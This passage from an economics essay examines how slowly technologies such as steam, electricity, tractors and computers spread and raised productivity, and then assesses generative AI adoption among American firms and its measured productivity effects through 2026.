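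The AI studied included machine vision for quality control, software that predicts when equipment will fail, and AI-guided robots. It predates the chatbots and other generative tools released from late 2022. Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. The study combines answers about different uses into an index measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely plants differ from one another.

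Plants with one standard deviation more AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for size, industry, age, equipment, management practices and other digital technology. When McElheran and colleagues compared each firm with itself between 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2%. Struggling plants turning to AI probably does not explain these losses, since McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) find in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that earlier productivity does not predict AI use.

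Another estimate in the 2025 study is far larger, a 44% productivity loss for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use. It comes from comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. The comparison rests on the assumption that AI expertise makes adoption easier without otherwise affecting how well a factory runs. Plants without this barrier used only 0.08 standard deviations more AI, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. The estimate is so large because the method attributes the whole productivity gap to that small difference in AI use and scales it up to a full standard deviation.

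If the two groups of plants differed in some other way that affected productivity, scaling would magnify that error too. The study checked for this in job shops, which make small custom orders, and in single-plant firms, where expertise made no difference to AI use. Productivity did not differ significantly there either, as expected if the groups had no other relevant difference. But the 44% applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose decision depended on having the expertise, and these plants had unusually little digital data. The losses of 1 to 2% are a better guide to the typical adopter.

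Changes within the plants may help explain why productivity fell. AI use led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. Productivity fell most at plants more than 25 years old. At many of these, workers on the factory floor had known the production targets and helped review performance, but AI adoption led the plants to abandon some of these practices. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' productivity loss to this change.

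These losses are real, unlike the dip in the original J-curve, which came from mismeasurement. In the example of the firm redesigning its business, true productivity never fell, because the firm was making useful assets that nobody counted in place of the missing goods. An old factory that drops a good management practice does become less productive, and better national accounts would not remove that loss as they would the original dip.

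The recovery is harder to establish. Among firms that survived to 2021, those with AI use one standard deviation higher in 2017 had about 0.8% more growth in employment over four years, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in output per worker. The gain in output per worker was about 2% for the youngest firms and smaller for older ones.

An average gain of 0.3% is small beside an earlier loss of about 2%. The two figures are based on different measures of productivity, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that the typical firm had made up only a fraction of its loss by 2021. Firms that failed in the meantime are missing from the later figures, which probably makes the recovery look better than it was. The study did not observe whether or when the average adopter came out ahead, so it supports the initial fall in the J-curve much better than the later rise.

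### What would count against a J-curve

People can use a J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing figure. If they respond to every bad year by saying that the rise is still to come, they aren't making a prediction. In the numerical example, measured output falls to 96 and then 93. If the redesign had failed and the hidden assets had earned nothing, output would have fallen to 96 and then 92, so for two years an observer could hardly have told a sound investment from a failed one.

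The J-curve explanation is hard to test for software because the dip lasts so long. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, software's J-curve began in the 1990s and in 2017 was still in its early phase, when productivity is underestimated. Their calculations for AI had a similar problem. Recorded corporate investment in AI was $26–39 billion in 2016, and they estimated that each dollar would need $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment alongside it to explain the shortfall in GDP growth. They called this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, and they did not show that the investment had been made.

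The theory predicts that once investment in a technology grows more slowly than the stock of it, measured productivity growth will exceed its true rate. Computer hardware reached that stage after the dot-com bust and again after the financial crisis. The 2018 paper estimates that the boost in 2016 was only about 0.2 percentage points, in a period of very weak growth, so the rising part of a J-curve can evidently be too small to notice.

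The clearest evidence against a J-curve for AI would be measured productivity failing to pick up long after firms stopped increasing their spending on AI. It would also count against the theory if the firms and industries that invested most in retraining and redesign later did no better than those that only bought the software. A third warning sign would be no hidden investment in training and reorganisation. Time spent on these shows up in payrolls, consultants' bills and staff surveys, even if the national accounts do not treat it as investment. If firms spent mostly on subscriptions that few employees used, there would be no uncounted asset to produce a later surge in productivity.

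A forecast also needs a date. The firms that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied saw their largest gains from computers over five to seven years. That is a reasonable standard for a single firm, but not for a whole economy, where firms adopt at different times. For the manufacturers that used AI most heavily in 2017, the seven years ended in 2024. If later census data show that they were still less productive than similar firms by then, the J-curve forecast will have been wrong for them on the timescale seen with computers.

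## What makes diffusion slow, and whether it is speeding up

The J-curve describes what happens to a firm after it invests in a new technology, but not why many firms wait years before investing. Some wait because early machines are poor or expensive, which better engineering can fix. Others wait because they would have to retrain staff, rebuild plants or win over their workers. Economists have found both kinds of delay in the history of technology, and the two are often hard to tell apart.

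### The cost of adapting a technology

Users must do some of the follow-on invention that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described, fitting a general-purpose technology to their own business. Later economists called this work "co-invention". Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb review the evidence on its cost in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. If co-invention causes much of the delay, organisations that can do it cheaply should adopt first and gain most.

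Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein tested the first prediction with data on how 86,879 American business sites used the internet in 2000. Email and web browsing, which take little expertise, were somewhat more common outside the big cities, where cheap communication was worth more. Advanced uses, such as software for managing a company's resources or customer relations, were more common in large cities, where specialists were easier to find. Rural firms were already using the internet for simpler things, so ignorance of it probably doesn't explain the difference.

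A study of American hospitals by David Dranove and colleagues supports the second prediction. Electronic medical records lowered costs after several years at large hospitals and at those in cities with many health IT workers. Hospitals without a large local pool of such workers still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption, and had seen little benefit. The length of this kind of lag therefore depends on the supply of skilled people as well as on the age of the technology.

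### Old plants and old skills

David argued that the owners of working steam-powered factories had little reason to replace them, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a steam mill costs 10 a year to run, an electric mill costs 7, and building either kind adds 4 a year. An owner who has already paid for a steam mill keeps it, because running it costs 10 a year and replacing it with an electric mill would cost 11. A newcomer, who has to build a mill either way, chooses electric because it costs 11 a year and steam would cost 14.

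Know-how can also tie a firm to an old technology, since workers who have spent years learning to run a steam mill lose some of that skill when the firm switches. In *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, Atkeson and Kehoe built a mathematical model of this reluctance to abandon expertise. The model produces slow diffusion and a delay in productivity growth similar to those seen after electrification. The published version, *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (2007), sets the speed of learning from data on how American factories develop as they age. It finds that a similar delay will follow other inventions only if people already know a great deal about the old technology.

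This condition implies that places with little expertise in the old technology should switch sooner. The Japanese workshops that went straight from hand looms to electric ones are consistent with that prediction. But a model can reproduce a delay even if its explanation is wrong, and other explanations also fit electrification.

Workers sometimes have reasons to resist a new technology. In the lecture slides *Diffusion*, Bryan (2024) describes football makers in Pakistan who did not adopt a more efficient method to prepare the balls. The firms paid workers by the piece, so workers lost wages while they learned the method and earned nothing extra for wasting less material. This gave them an incentive to hide how well it worked. Laws can also delay adoption. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025) cites Britain's "Red Flag" laws, which made early motor vehicles travel at walking pace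 behind a person on foot.

### When a new technology does not yet pay

In other cases, people were right to wait before adopting a technology. In the late eighteenth century, the spinning jenny, which let one worker spin many threads at once, spread in England but not widely in France or India. Bryan cites the economic historian Robert Allen's estimate that French and Indian wages were too low for the machine to pay for itself. It became worth buying there only once its price had fallen relative to wages.

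Griliches reached a similar conclusion about hybrid corn. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies went first to the regions where they expected to profit most. This explains much of the difference in when adoption began. Once suitable seed was available, farmers switched faster where it added more to their income per acre. The southern states started late partly because suitable seed arrived late, so their late start isn't evidence that southern farmers were unusually cautious.

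Sociologists have put more weight on information. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross found in 1943 that many Iowa farmers knew about hybrid corn in the early 1930s but did not commonly plant it until the end of the decade. They attributed adoption to neighbours who vouched for the seed. The two accounts are compatible, because neighbours notice a large gain more easily.

### The farm tractor

The tractor is a good test of these explanations because many economists thought American farmers had been irrationally slow to buy it. Only 4% of American farms had a tractor by 1920, according to Arena Magazine, and farms still had more than 26 million horses and mules. By 1960 about 3 million were left. Yet the price of a mid-sized tractor, adjusted for inflation, was about the same in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s. The historian Sally Clarke calculated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned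 a tractor, another should have bought one.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers were not slow to adopt tractors. In their model, a farmer chooses the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year at that year's prices. The farmer can rent all of them, so nobody has to save up for a tractor or own a farm large enough to make full use of one. The model also leaves out habits, learning and any shortage of credit.

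Wages matter in the model because horses need more labour than tractors. Suppose a field takes 10 hours of work with horses that cost $4, or 4 hours with a tractor that costs $8. At a wage of $0.50 an hour, the total cost is $9 with horses and $10 with the tractor. At $1 an hour, it is $14 with horses and $12 with the tractor, so the tractor becomes the cheaper choice even though its price has not changed. Real farm wages in America were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Tractors spread fastest after 1940.

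The other factor is tractor quality. Manuelli and Seshadri used the prices and specifications of almost every tractor model made between 1919 and 1955 to estimate how much useful work an average new tractor provided. Their quality index more than doubled over the period, while the average price rose only modestly. A farmer who bought a tractor in 1950 therefore got much more for the money than the price alone suggests.

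Rapid improvement can also be a reason to wait. In the model, the yearly cost of having a tractor, leaving out fuel and repairs, is:

yearly cost = *p* × [1 − (1 − *δ*) × *g* / (1 + *r*)]

Here *p* is the price of a new tractor, *δ* (delta) is the share of its usefulness that it loses in a year, *r* is the interest rate, and *g* is next year's cost of a given amount of tractor quality divided by this year's. Suppose a $1,000 tractor loses 10% of its usefulness a year and interest is 5%. If tractors are not getting cheaper for their quality, *g* is 1 and the yearly cost is $143. If the same quality will cost 10% less next year, *g* is 0.9 and the yearly cost rises to $229, because the old machine will lose more resale value. Faster progress eventually makes a technology more attractive, but it can make this year a bad time to buy.

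Manuelli and Seshadri set some of the model's parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960, so the test is how well the model predicts the path between those years. With actual prices, wages and interest rates as inputs, the predicted number of tractors closely followed the actual S-shaped curve. The model also reproduced much of the fall in farm employment, with a correlation of 0.73 between prediction and data.

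They then held one input constant at a time. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With quality fixed at its 1910 level, it predicted far too few in every decade, especially after 1940. Holding the price of horses constant made hardly any difference. These experiments suggest that quality mattered at least as much as wages, although Manuelli and Seshadri describe wages as the more important cause.

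The result depends heavily on how easily farmers could replace horses with tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that when horse power became 1% more expensive relative to tractor power, farmers raised the ratio of tractor power to horse power by about 5.5%. When they assumed a response of 1% instead, their model predicted far too few tractors.

Some inertia may also have gone undetected. The model leaves out adjustment costs, and Manuelli and Seshadri acknowledge that its use of five-year averages of prices and wages partly makes up for this. Horses also disappeared more slowly after 1940 than the model predicts, as we would expect if some farmers kept theirs after tractors had become the cheaper choice.

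A larger omission is that Manuelli and Seshadri do not explain why tractors improved so slowly. They take the quality of each year's machines as given, so their study shows that farmers responded sensibly to the tractors on sale, but not that those tractors were as good as they could have been.

### Why corn farmers waited longer than wheat farmers

In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, Gross (2017) examines what early tractors could do. Most tractors sold in the 1920s had fixed wheels and sat low to the ground. They could plough a field or pull a grain harvester but could not drive between rows of growing corn without crushing it. A 1922 study found that such a tractor could do 77% of the field work for common grains but only 38% for row crops. A corn farmer who bought one still had to keep almost as many horses as before.

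International Harvester began selling the Farmall, a tractor for row crops, in 1925. It had high clearance, and the farmer could adjust the spacing between its wheels. Competitors copied it, and general-purpose models made up over 85% of the tractors that the four leading manufacturers produced between 1933 and 1940.

Adoption followed the same sequence. Between 1925 and 1930, a county's tractor ownership rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for each additional 1% of its farmland planted with wheat, while the share planted with corn made no difference. The pattern reversed in the 1930s. Gross finds that this holds after accounting for farm size, local wages, access to credit and New Deal relief. He estimates that tractor use in the Midwest would have been 25.7% higher in 1930 if corn regions had adopted tractors as quickly as wheat regions.

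Gross's findings strengthen the case that farmers were waiting for a better machine, but they also show why it was late. International Harvester's project to develop a general-purpose tractor first appears in its records in 1919. In 1921, its executives voted to stop funding the project, and only money set aside by the company's president kept it going. Ford, which dominated the market, had no such project. Gross argues that manufacturers had too little reason to develop a general-purpose tractor because much of the benefit would go to companies that made the equipment it pulled. A delay that looks like unfinished engineering can therefore also come from slowness in the organisations doing the engineering.

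### Adoption lags around the world

Individual cases cannot show whether diffusion has become faster in general. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years around an average of 47 in their 2008 draft.

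Many countries have no records from the year a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the shape of later growth. Leaving out the adjustments for national income, their equation is:

ln(use) = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

Here *t* is the year, *τ* (tau) is the year the technology was invented, and *D* is the adoption lag in years. A higher *a* means the country uses more of the technology throughout, and *b* is a steady trend. The last term grows quickly just after a technology arrives and then levels off. Ten years after arrival, it adds a tenth as much growth as after one year. So if use is still growing steeply, the country probably adopted recently.

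This method sometimes gives odd results. The 2008 draft measures electricity's lag from the opening of the Pearl Street power station in New York, yet its estimates imply that the United States adopted electricity 20 years later. The method works better for mobile phones. It implies an American lag of 10 years from the first call in 1973, which matches the start of commercial service in the United States in 1983. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing technologies than for dating the first use in a particular country.

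The table compares these averages with the lags for Britain and the United States from earlier sections. "Average country" means the average lag in the 2008 draft.

| Technology | Counted from | Counted to | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | Watt's patent, 1769 | Parity with water power in Britain, 1830 | 61 |
| Steam engines | Watt's patent, 1769 | Start of the peak effect on British productivity, about 1850 | about 80 |
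| Steam and motor ships | First American steamboat patent, 1788 | Adoption in the average country | 118 |
| Electricity | Pearl Street, 1882 | Just over half of American factory drive, 1919 | 37 |
| Electricity | Pearl Street, 1882 | Start of the American factory productivity surge, 1919 | 37 |
| Electricity | Pearl Street, 1882 | Adoption in the average country | 57 |
| Computers | UNIVAC I, 1951 | Start of the American productivity surge, 1995 | 44 |
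| Personal computers | First computer with a microprocessor, 1973 | Adoption in the average country | 14 |
| Mobile phones | First call, 1973 | Adoption in the average country | 15 |

The average country's adoption lag fell from over a century for steamships to about 15 years for personal computers and mobile phones. The lag before a productivity surge did not fall in the same way. Counted from UNIVAC, computers took slightly longer than electricity to reach one. No such lag can be given for mobile phones because there was no obvious surge, and American productivity growth slowed after 2004, while mobile phone use was still spreading.

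Comin and Hobijn estimate that the delay between a technology's invention and its adoption by countries shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that the technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet or recent globalisation.

Part of this trend may arise because the data end in 2003. A country that had not adopted mobile phones by then has no lag to include in the average, and no recorded lag for a technology invented in 1973 can exceed 30 years. The problem is most serious for MRI scanners, whose five-year average comes from only 12 countries, nearly all of them rich. The short lag for mobile phones is harder to attribute to the cutoff, because 83 of the 85 countries with enough data produced usable estimates.

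Newer technologies do not always spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a more recent World Intellectual Property Organization study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended this research to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Silicon solar cells and kidney transplants both date from 1954, but the average lag was 56 years for solar cells and 14 for kidney transplants. Electric cars had a lag of 37 years, counted from a General Motors prototype in 1973, while personal computers had a lag of 14 years from the same date.

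The invention date also affects these comparisons. Electric cars were on sale long before 1973, so their true lag is longer. The shortest lag in the study, two years, is for 4G mobile networks, which upgraded a system many countries already had. Solar power remained too expensive for most electricity grids for decades. Its long lag resembles those of the spinning jenny and the tractor, which buyers put off adopting until they were worth the price.

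Differences between countries also point to some social causes. In an earlier study of 21 countries, Comin and Hobijn found that where adoption lags mattered, low education levels and a lack of openness to trade largely explained them. *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that the countries that caught up most with the United States after the Second World War had also sped up their adoption of new technologies. This does not show whether faster adoption or growth came first, since a growing country can afford more machines.

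### Sooner, but not as deeply

Comin and Mestieri used data on 25 technologies in 139 countries to separate when a technology arrives in a country from how deeply it is used there. On a graph of telephones relative to national income, late arrival moves a country's curve to the right, while shallow use moves it down. The method adjusts for income, so a poor country counts as a shallow user only if it has few telephones even for its income.

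The gap in arrival times between Western countries and the rest has nearly closed. Comin and Mestieri's estimated trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 typically took about 37 years to reach Western countries (counting Japan as Western) and 79 years to reach the rest. For a technology invented in 1970, the figures are about 12 and 16 years.

The gap in depth of use between Western and other countries, however, has widened. By the same kind of calculation, typical use outside the West is estimated at about 55% of the Western level for a technology from 1820, and about 26% for one from 1970. Individual technologies vary widely around this trend. Comin and Mestieri calculate that changes in arrival times and depth of use together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. They do not try to explain why use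 remained shallow, although they mention barriers such as a lack of roads for cars and trucks.

This seems to conflict with *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which found that countries' use of technologies developed since 1925 converged three times as fast as their use of older ones. Both findings can be true, because a country that starts late may catch up quickly at first and then level off well below the leaders.

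Fink and colleagues report that the gap in depth has begun to close for the newest digital technologies. On their measure, use of 4G in developing countries was 135% of the level in advanced economies. But they measure 4G by how many people live within reach of a signal, not how many use it. For mobile phones and the internet, which they measure by the number of users, the figures were only about 43% and 44%. The closing gap may therefore reflect wider network coverage more than greater use.

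### Slow diffusion between firms

Even after a technology reaches a country, it can spread slowly. Economists often measure this by how long adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90%. Manuelli and Seshadri cite Arnulf Grübler's study of 265 innovations, in which the rise usually took 15 to 30 years. It took 54 years for steam locomotives and 25 for the diesels that replaced them, but only 4 to 12 for hybrid corn, depending on the place. Diesels could run on existing track, and a farmer could try hybrid corn by buying a bag of seed.

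Diffusion between American firms may even have slowed in recent decades. Bryan discusses work by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who note that the productivity gap between leading firms and the rest has widened since about 1980. They consider whether lagging firms have become less likely to adopt the leaders' methods, and the largest firms do now hold a greater share of patents. The economist James Bessen and others suggest instead that the leaders have pulled ahead by innovating more, which would widen the gap even if ideas spread between firms as quickly as before.

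## How far AI has spread since 2022, and its effect on productivity

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so people have had four years to adopt generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Individuals adopted it faster than they did computers or the internet. Businesses have moved more slowly, and most that use AI do so for a small part of their work. Economists disagree about whether it has yet raised national productivity.

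Counting from the industrial AI that some American factories already used in 2017 would make every lag longer.

### First adoption

By November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for work, up from 33% in August 2024. The share of adults who used it for other purposes rose from 36% to 50% over the same period. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports these figures from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly household survey.

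Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ran that survey, compared generative AI with older technologies. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, about a quarter of American workers used a computer at work. The figure for generative AI was 41% after the same length of time. About 20% of adults used the internet two years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995, and generative AI passed that level in less time.

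AI was easier to start using, however. A personal computer in 1984 could cost thousands of dollars, whereas ChatGPT had a free version and ran on phones and computers people already owned. The 4G mobile network also built on existing equipment and had an even shorter adoption lag, so quick first adoption does not imply that the later stages will be quick.

Firms are further behind. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a chart in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's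 AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six latest survey rounds and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

These figures allow a rough forecast with the logistic equation. If every firm will eventually use AI, a rise from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months implies a *γ* of about 0.5 a year. Half of firms would then use AI by the end of 2028, and the climb from 10% to 90% would take about nine years, compared with the 15 to 30 that Grübler usually found for earlier innovations. But if only 60% will ever use it, the same figures imply that adoption will rise fastest around mid-2027 and then slow. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which ceiling is right.

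Over shorter periods, firms' plans have predicted adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and adoption had matched that by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Around the end of 2025, firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. Adoption reached that level slightly late. It was 19.8% in early May and had passed 22% by October.

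### Why estimates for firms range from 18% to 90%

Other surveys give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The share was 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census figures with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment records from Ramp, a spending-management company. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, reports another estimate, from the World Bank.

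| Estimate | Share using AI | Whom it covers | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, counting firms | 18% | US businesses, November 2025 to January 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | 32% | The same businesses | The same |
| World Bank | 42.7% | Formal US firms, 2025–26 | Some form of AI |
| Ramp | 55.9% | US businesses in Ramp's records, September 2026 | A payment for an AI product during the month |
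| Yotzov and colleagues | 78% | US firms, November 2025 | Any technology on a list, including robotics |
| McKinsey | Nearly 90% | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function |

Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because some count every firm equally and others weight firms by employment. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of the workers, according to TechInformed. It argues that this reconciles an estimate of 18% with one of 78%, but weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on the Census Bureau's 2026 AI supplement, finds that weighting the Bureau's survey answers by employment raises the figure from 18% to 32%. The remaining 46 points must come from differences in the questions and in who answers them.

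Wording matters, since the Census figure rose from about 10% to over 17% when the Bureau broadened its question. A bakery that used a chatbot to write a job advertisement would count only under the new version. The executives chose from a list of technologies that included autonomous vehicles and image processing. Such a list reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget, and it includes systems much older than ChatGPT. Only 41% of firms in the four countries said they used language models to generate text. The Census question changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau, following an executive order, began asking businesses about "Super Intelligence", which could confuse some of them.

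Ramp's payment records don't rely on people's memory, but its customers are not typical of American businesses. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's index also misses free tools and AI features built into other software. These omissions may explain why health care ranks below manufacturing and retail in Ramp's data, although the Census Bureau finds that health care businesses use AI more than the average firm. McKinsey's respondents are even less typical, since 36% of them work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

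The Census survey is the best guide to how many businesses have adopted AI, but it probably misses some of their employees' use of it. In late 2025, firms that reported using AI employed 32% of workers, yet 41% of workers in a separate survey said they used generative AI for work. The two surveys cover somewhat different groups of workers, so the gap is approximate, but it suggests that some people use AI in firms whose managers don't know about it or don't count it.

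### How much of the work involves AI

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said they personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours in a typical working week. Of these executives, 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. American employees who answered a similar question averaged about 1.8 hours, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week.

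Use is growing quickly from this low level. In Britain, the only country with an earlier survey round, average use among executives rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year, and the share who never used AI fell from 45% to 25%.

Spending also varies widely by industry. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that American firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee on AI in 2026, 74% more than in 2025, while manufacturers expected to spend nearly $900. Most of this money goes on subscriptions, services and similar purchases rather than on rebuilding the business around AI. An article published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, describes adoption as "broad but shallow" and reports that such purchases make up 65% of AI spending in smaller firms and 54% in large ones.

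OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. Revenue is in some ways a better measure of depth of use than the number of adopters, because many customers pay by the amount they use.

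Revenue can rise tenfold while executives use AI for only an hour or two a week if a minority of customers use it very heavily. Programmers are the most likely heavy users. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) cites research showing that use of Anthropic's Claude is concentrated in software development, technical writing and analysis. Hours are also a poor measure of use when AI works unattended. A programmer might spend ten minutes describing a task that an AI agent then works on for several hours, which adds a lot to the bill but little to the time the programmer reports.

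AI revenue is weak evidence of an effect on productivity, because it measures what customers pay, not what they gain. If a firm spends $2,000 per employee on AI and produces $2,000 more per employee as a result, the AI company's revenue grows, but the firm's output after subtracting the cost of the AI is no higher. Some of the revenue also comes from consumers, other countries and AI start-ups that resell the models.

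### Effects that executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked the executives how AI had changed sales per employee at their firms over the previous three years. In the March 2026 version of the paper, 89% said it had made no difference, and more than 90% said the same about employment. A February version gave the share reporting no impact only as over 80%. To estimate the average effect, Yotzov and colleagues counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which implied that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over the three years.

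In the American and British surveys, these executives' forecasts of sales and employment have generally been close to what happened a year later. Estimating the effect of AI is harder, because they have to know what sales would have been without it. An executive whose firm gained 0.5% from AI over three years would probably not notice, and might well answer "no impact". If all the firms that gave that answer had gained 0.5%, the average would be about 0.7% instead of 0.29%.

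The time people spend using AI provides a rough check. If employees use AI for 4.5% of their working week and get a third more done in those hours, output per hour should rise by about 1.5%. The executives' average is a fifth of that. Perhaps AI raises output in those hours by less than a third, or perhaps the time it saves does not lead to extra sales. Soto and colleagues raise the second possibility when discussing experiments in which AI speeds up a single task, such as writing code. They say a 10% improvement in one step may do little for a firm whose delays are elsewhere.

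An October 2026 revision of the survey, which Orrell summarises, has higher figures. It finds that 78% of firms use AI and that executives think it added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the previous three years, about twice the rate implied by the March version. They expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. Part of the increase between versions may only reflect a change in the mix of firms.

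### National productivity

Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in American nonfarm businesses and 0.3% in manufacturing in the third quarter of 2026, according to official figures in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Because the 3.6% is an annual rate, nonfarm productivity rose by about 0.9% during the quarter itself. It grew 2.1% over the full year, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the three earlier quarters must have averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%.

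The growth rate for the year matches Bounfour and colleagues' average for the period since late 2019. The improvement on the previous business cycle's 1.5% began about three years before ChatGPT was released. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They find only a small effect from AI so far but expect large and persistent effects later.

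Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped to develop the productivity J-curve, disagrees about the present. In the Financial Times in February 2026, he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. New data showed that the economy had added fewer jobs than previously estimated, while output had remained strong, so each worker must have produced more than economists had thought. He suggested that firms were starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI. The economist Alex Imas at first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains from AI were not yet visible in national figures, but after a large upward revision in March 2026 he thought that they were.

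This view could still be right even though the pickup started early. Whatever raised productivity after 2019, such as the changes firms made during the pandemic, may have faded by 2024, and AI may then have kept growth at about 2% when it would otherwise have fallen back towards 1.5%. In that case, AI is responsible for up to 0.6 percentage points a year, and the executives' latest estimate of 0.2 points would account for a third of this. But growth in the latest year was 2.1%, well below Brynjolfsson's 2.7% for 2025, so his figure does not seem to have been the start of a steady acceleration.

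If AI were behind the recent growth, productivity should have grown faster in the industries that use it most. Soto and colleagues compared industries highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information, with less exposed ones, such as construction and hotels. Productivity did grow faster in the exposed industries, but it had also done so before generative AI, and they found no clear change in the trend for any group. Their note dates from July 2026, so the trend may have changed since then. Measurement errors could also hide a gain, as with computers, because statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue and may miss a fall in price.

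Spending on data centres also makes the national productivity figures harder to interpret. Soto and colleagues find that investment in software, computers and related construction contributed meaningfully to American economic growth in 2025 and early 2026, although equipment imports offset much of that contribution in some quarters. This spending can raise output per hour before the data centres' customers become more productive. It should affect total factor productivity less. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, finds that total factor productivity growth has not accelerated since generative AI arrived, after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. According to Orrell, Slok also finds that revenue per worker has risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500 share index.

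Research on individual firms is more favourable to Brynjolfsson. Long (2026), in *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point*, reports a study by Tania Babina and colleagues in which firms that increased their AI investment had about one percentage point more productivity growth a year between 2018 and 2024. AI may not have caused the whole difference, since well-managed, growing firms may invest more in AI. Much of the period also came before ChatGPT. Even if AI did cause the whole difference, the national effect could be small. If firms producing a fifth of the country's output each gained one point a year, national growth would rise by only 0.2 points.

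### A long lag, a short lag or no large effect

If AI follows electricity and computers, which took 37 and 44 years to produce a productivity surge, its surge will begin around 2060. A much shorter lag is also plausible. The firms that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied had their largest gains five to seven years after investing in computers. Most firms that now use AI started within the past three years, so on that pattern their largest gains would come around 2030. There may also be no surge. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He argues that, given the tasks current AI can do, "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). By contrast, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023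 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade.

National productivity figures cannot yet show which of these possibilities is correct, because all three imply a small effect after four years. Electric power had no visible effect on American productivity in 1886, four years after Pearl Street opened, and neither did personal computers in 1985. The figures are also too noisy to reveal a contribution of 0.2 percentage points a year, because annualized growth can rise from 1.6% to 3.6% in a single quarter.

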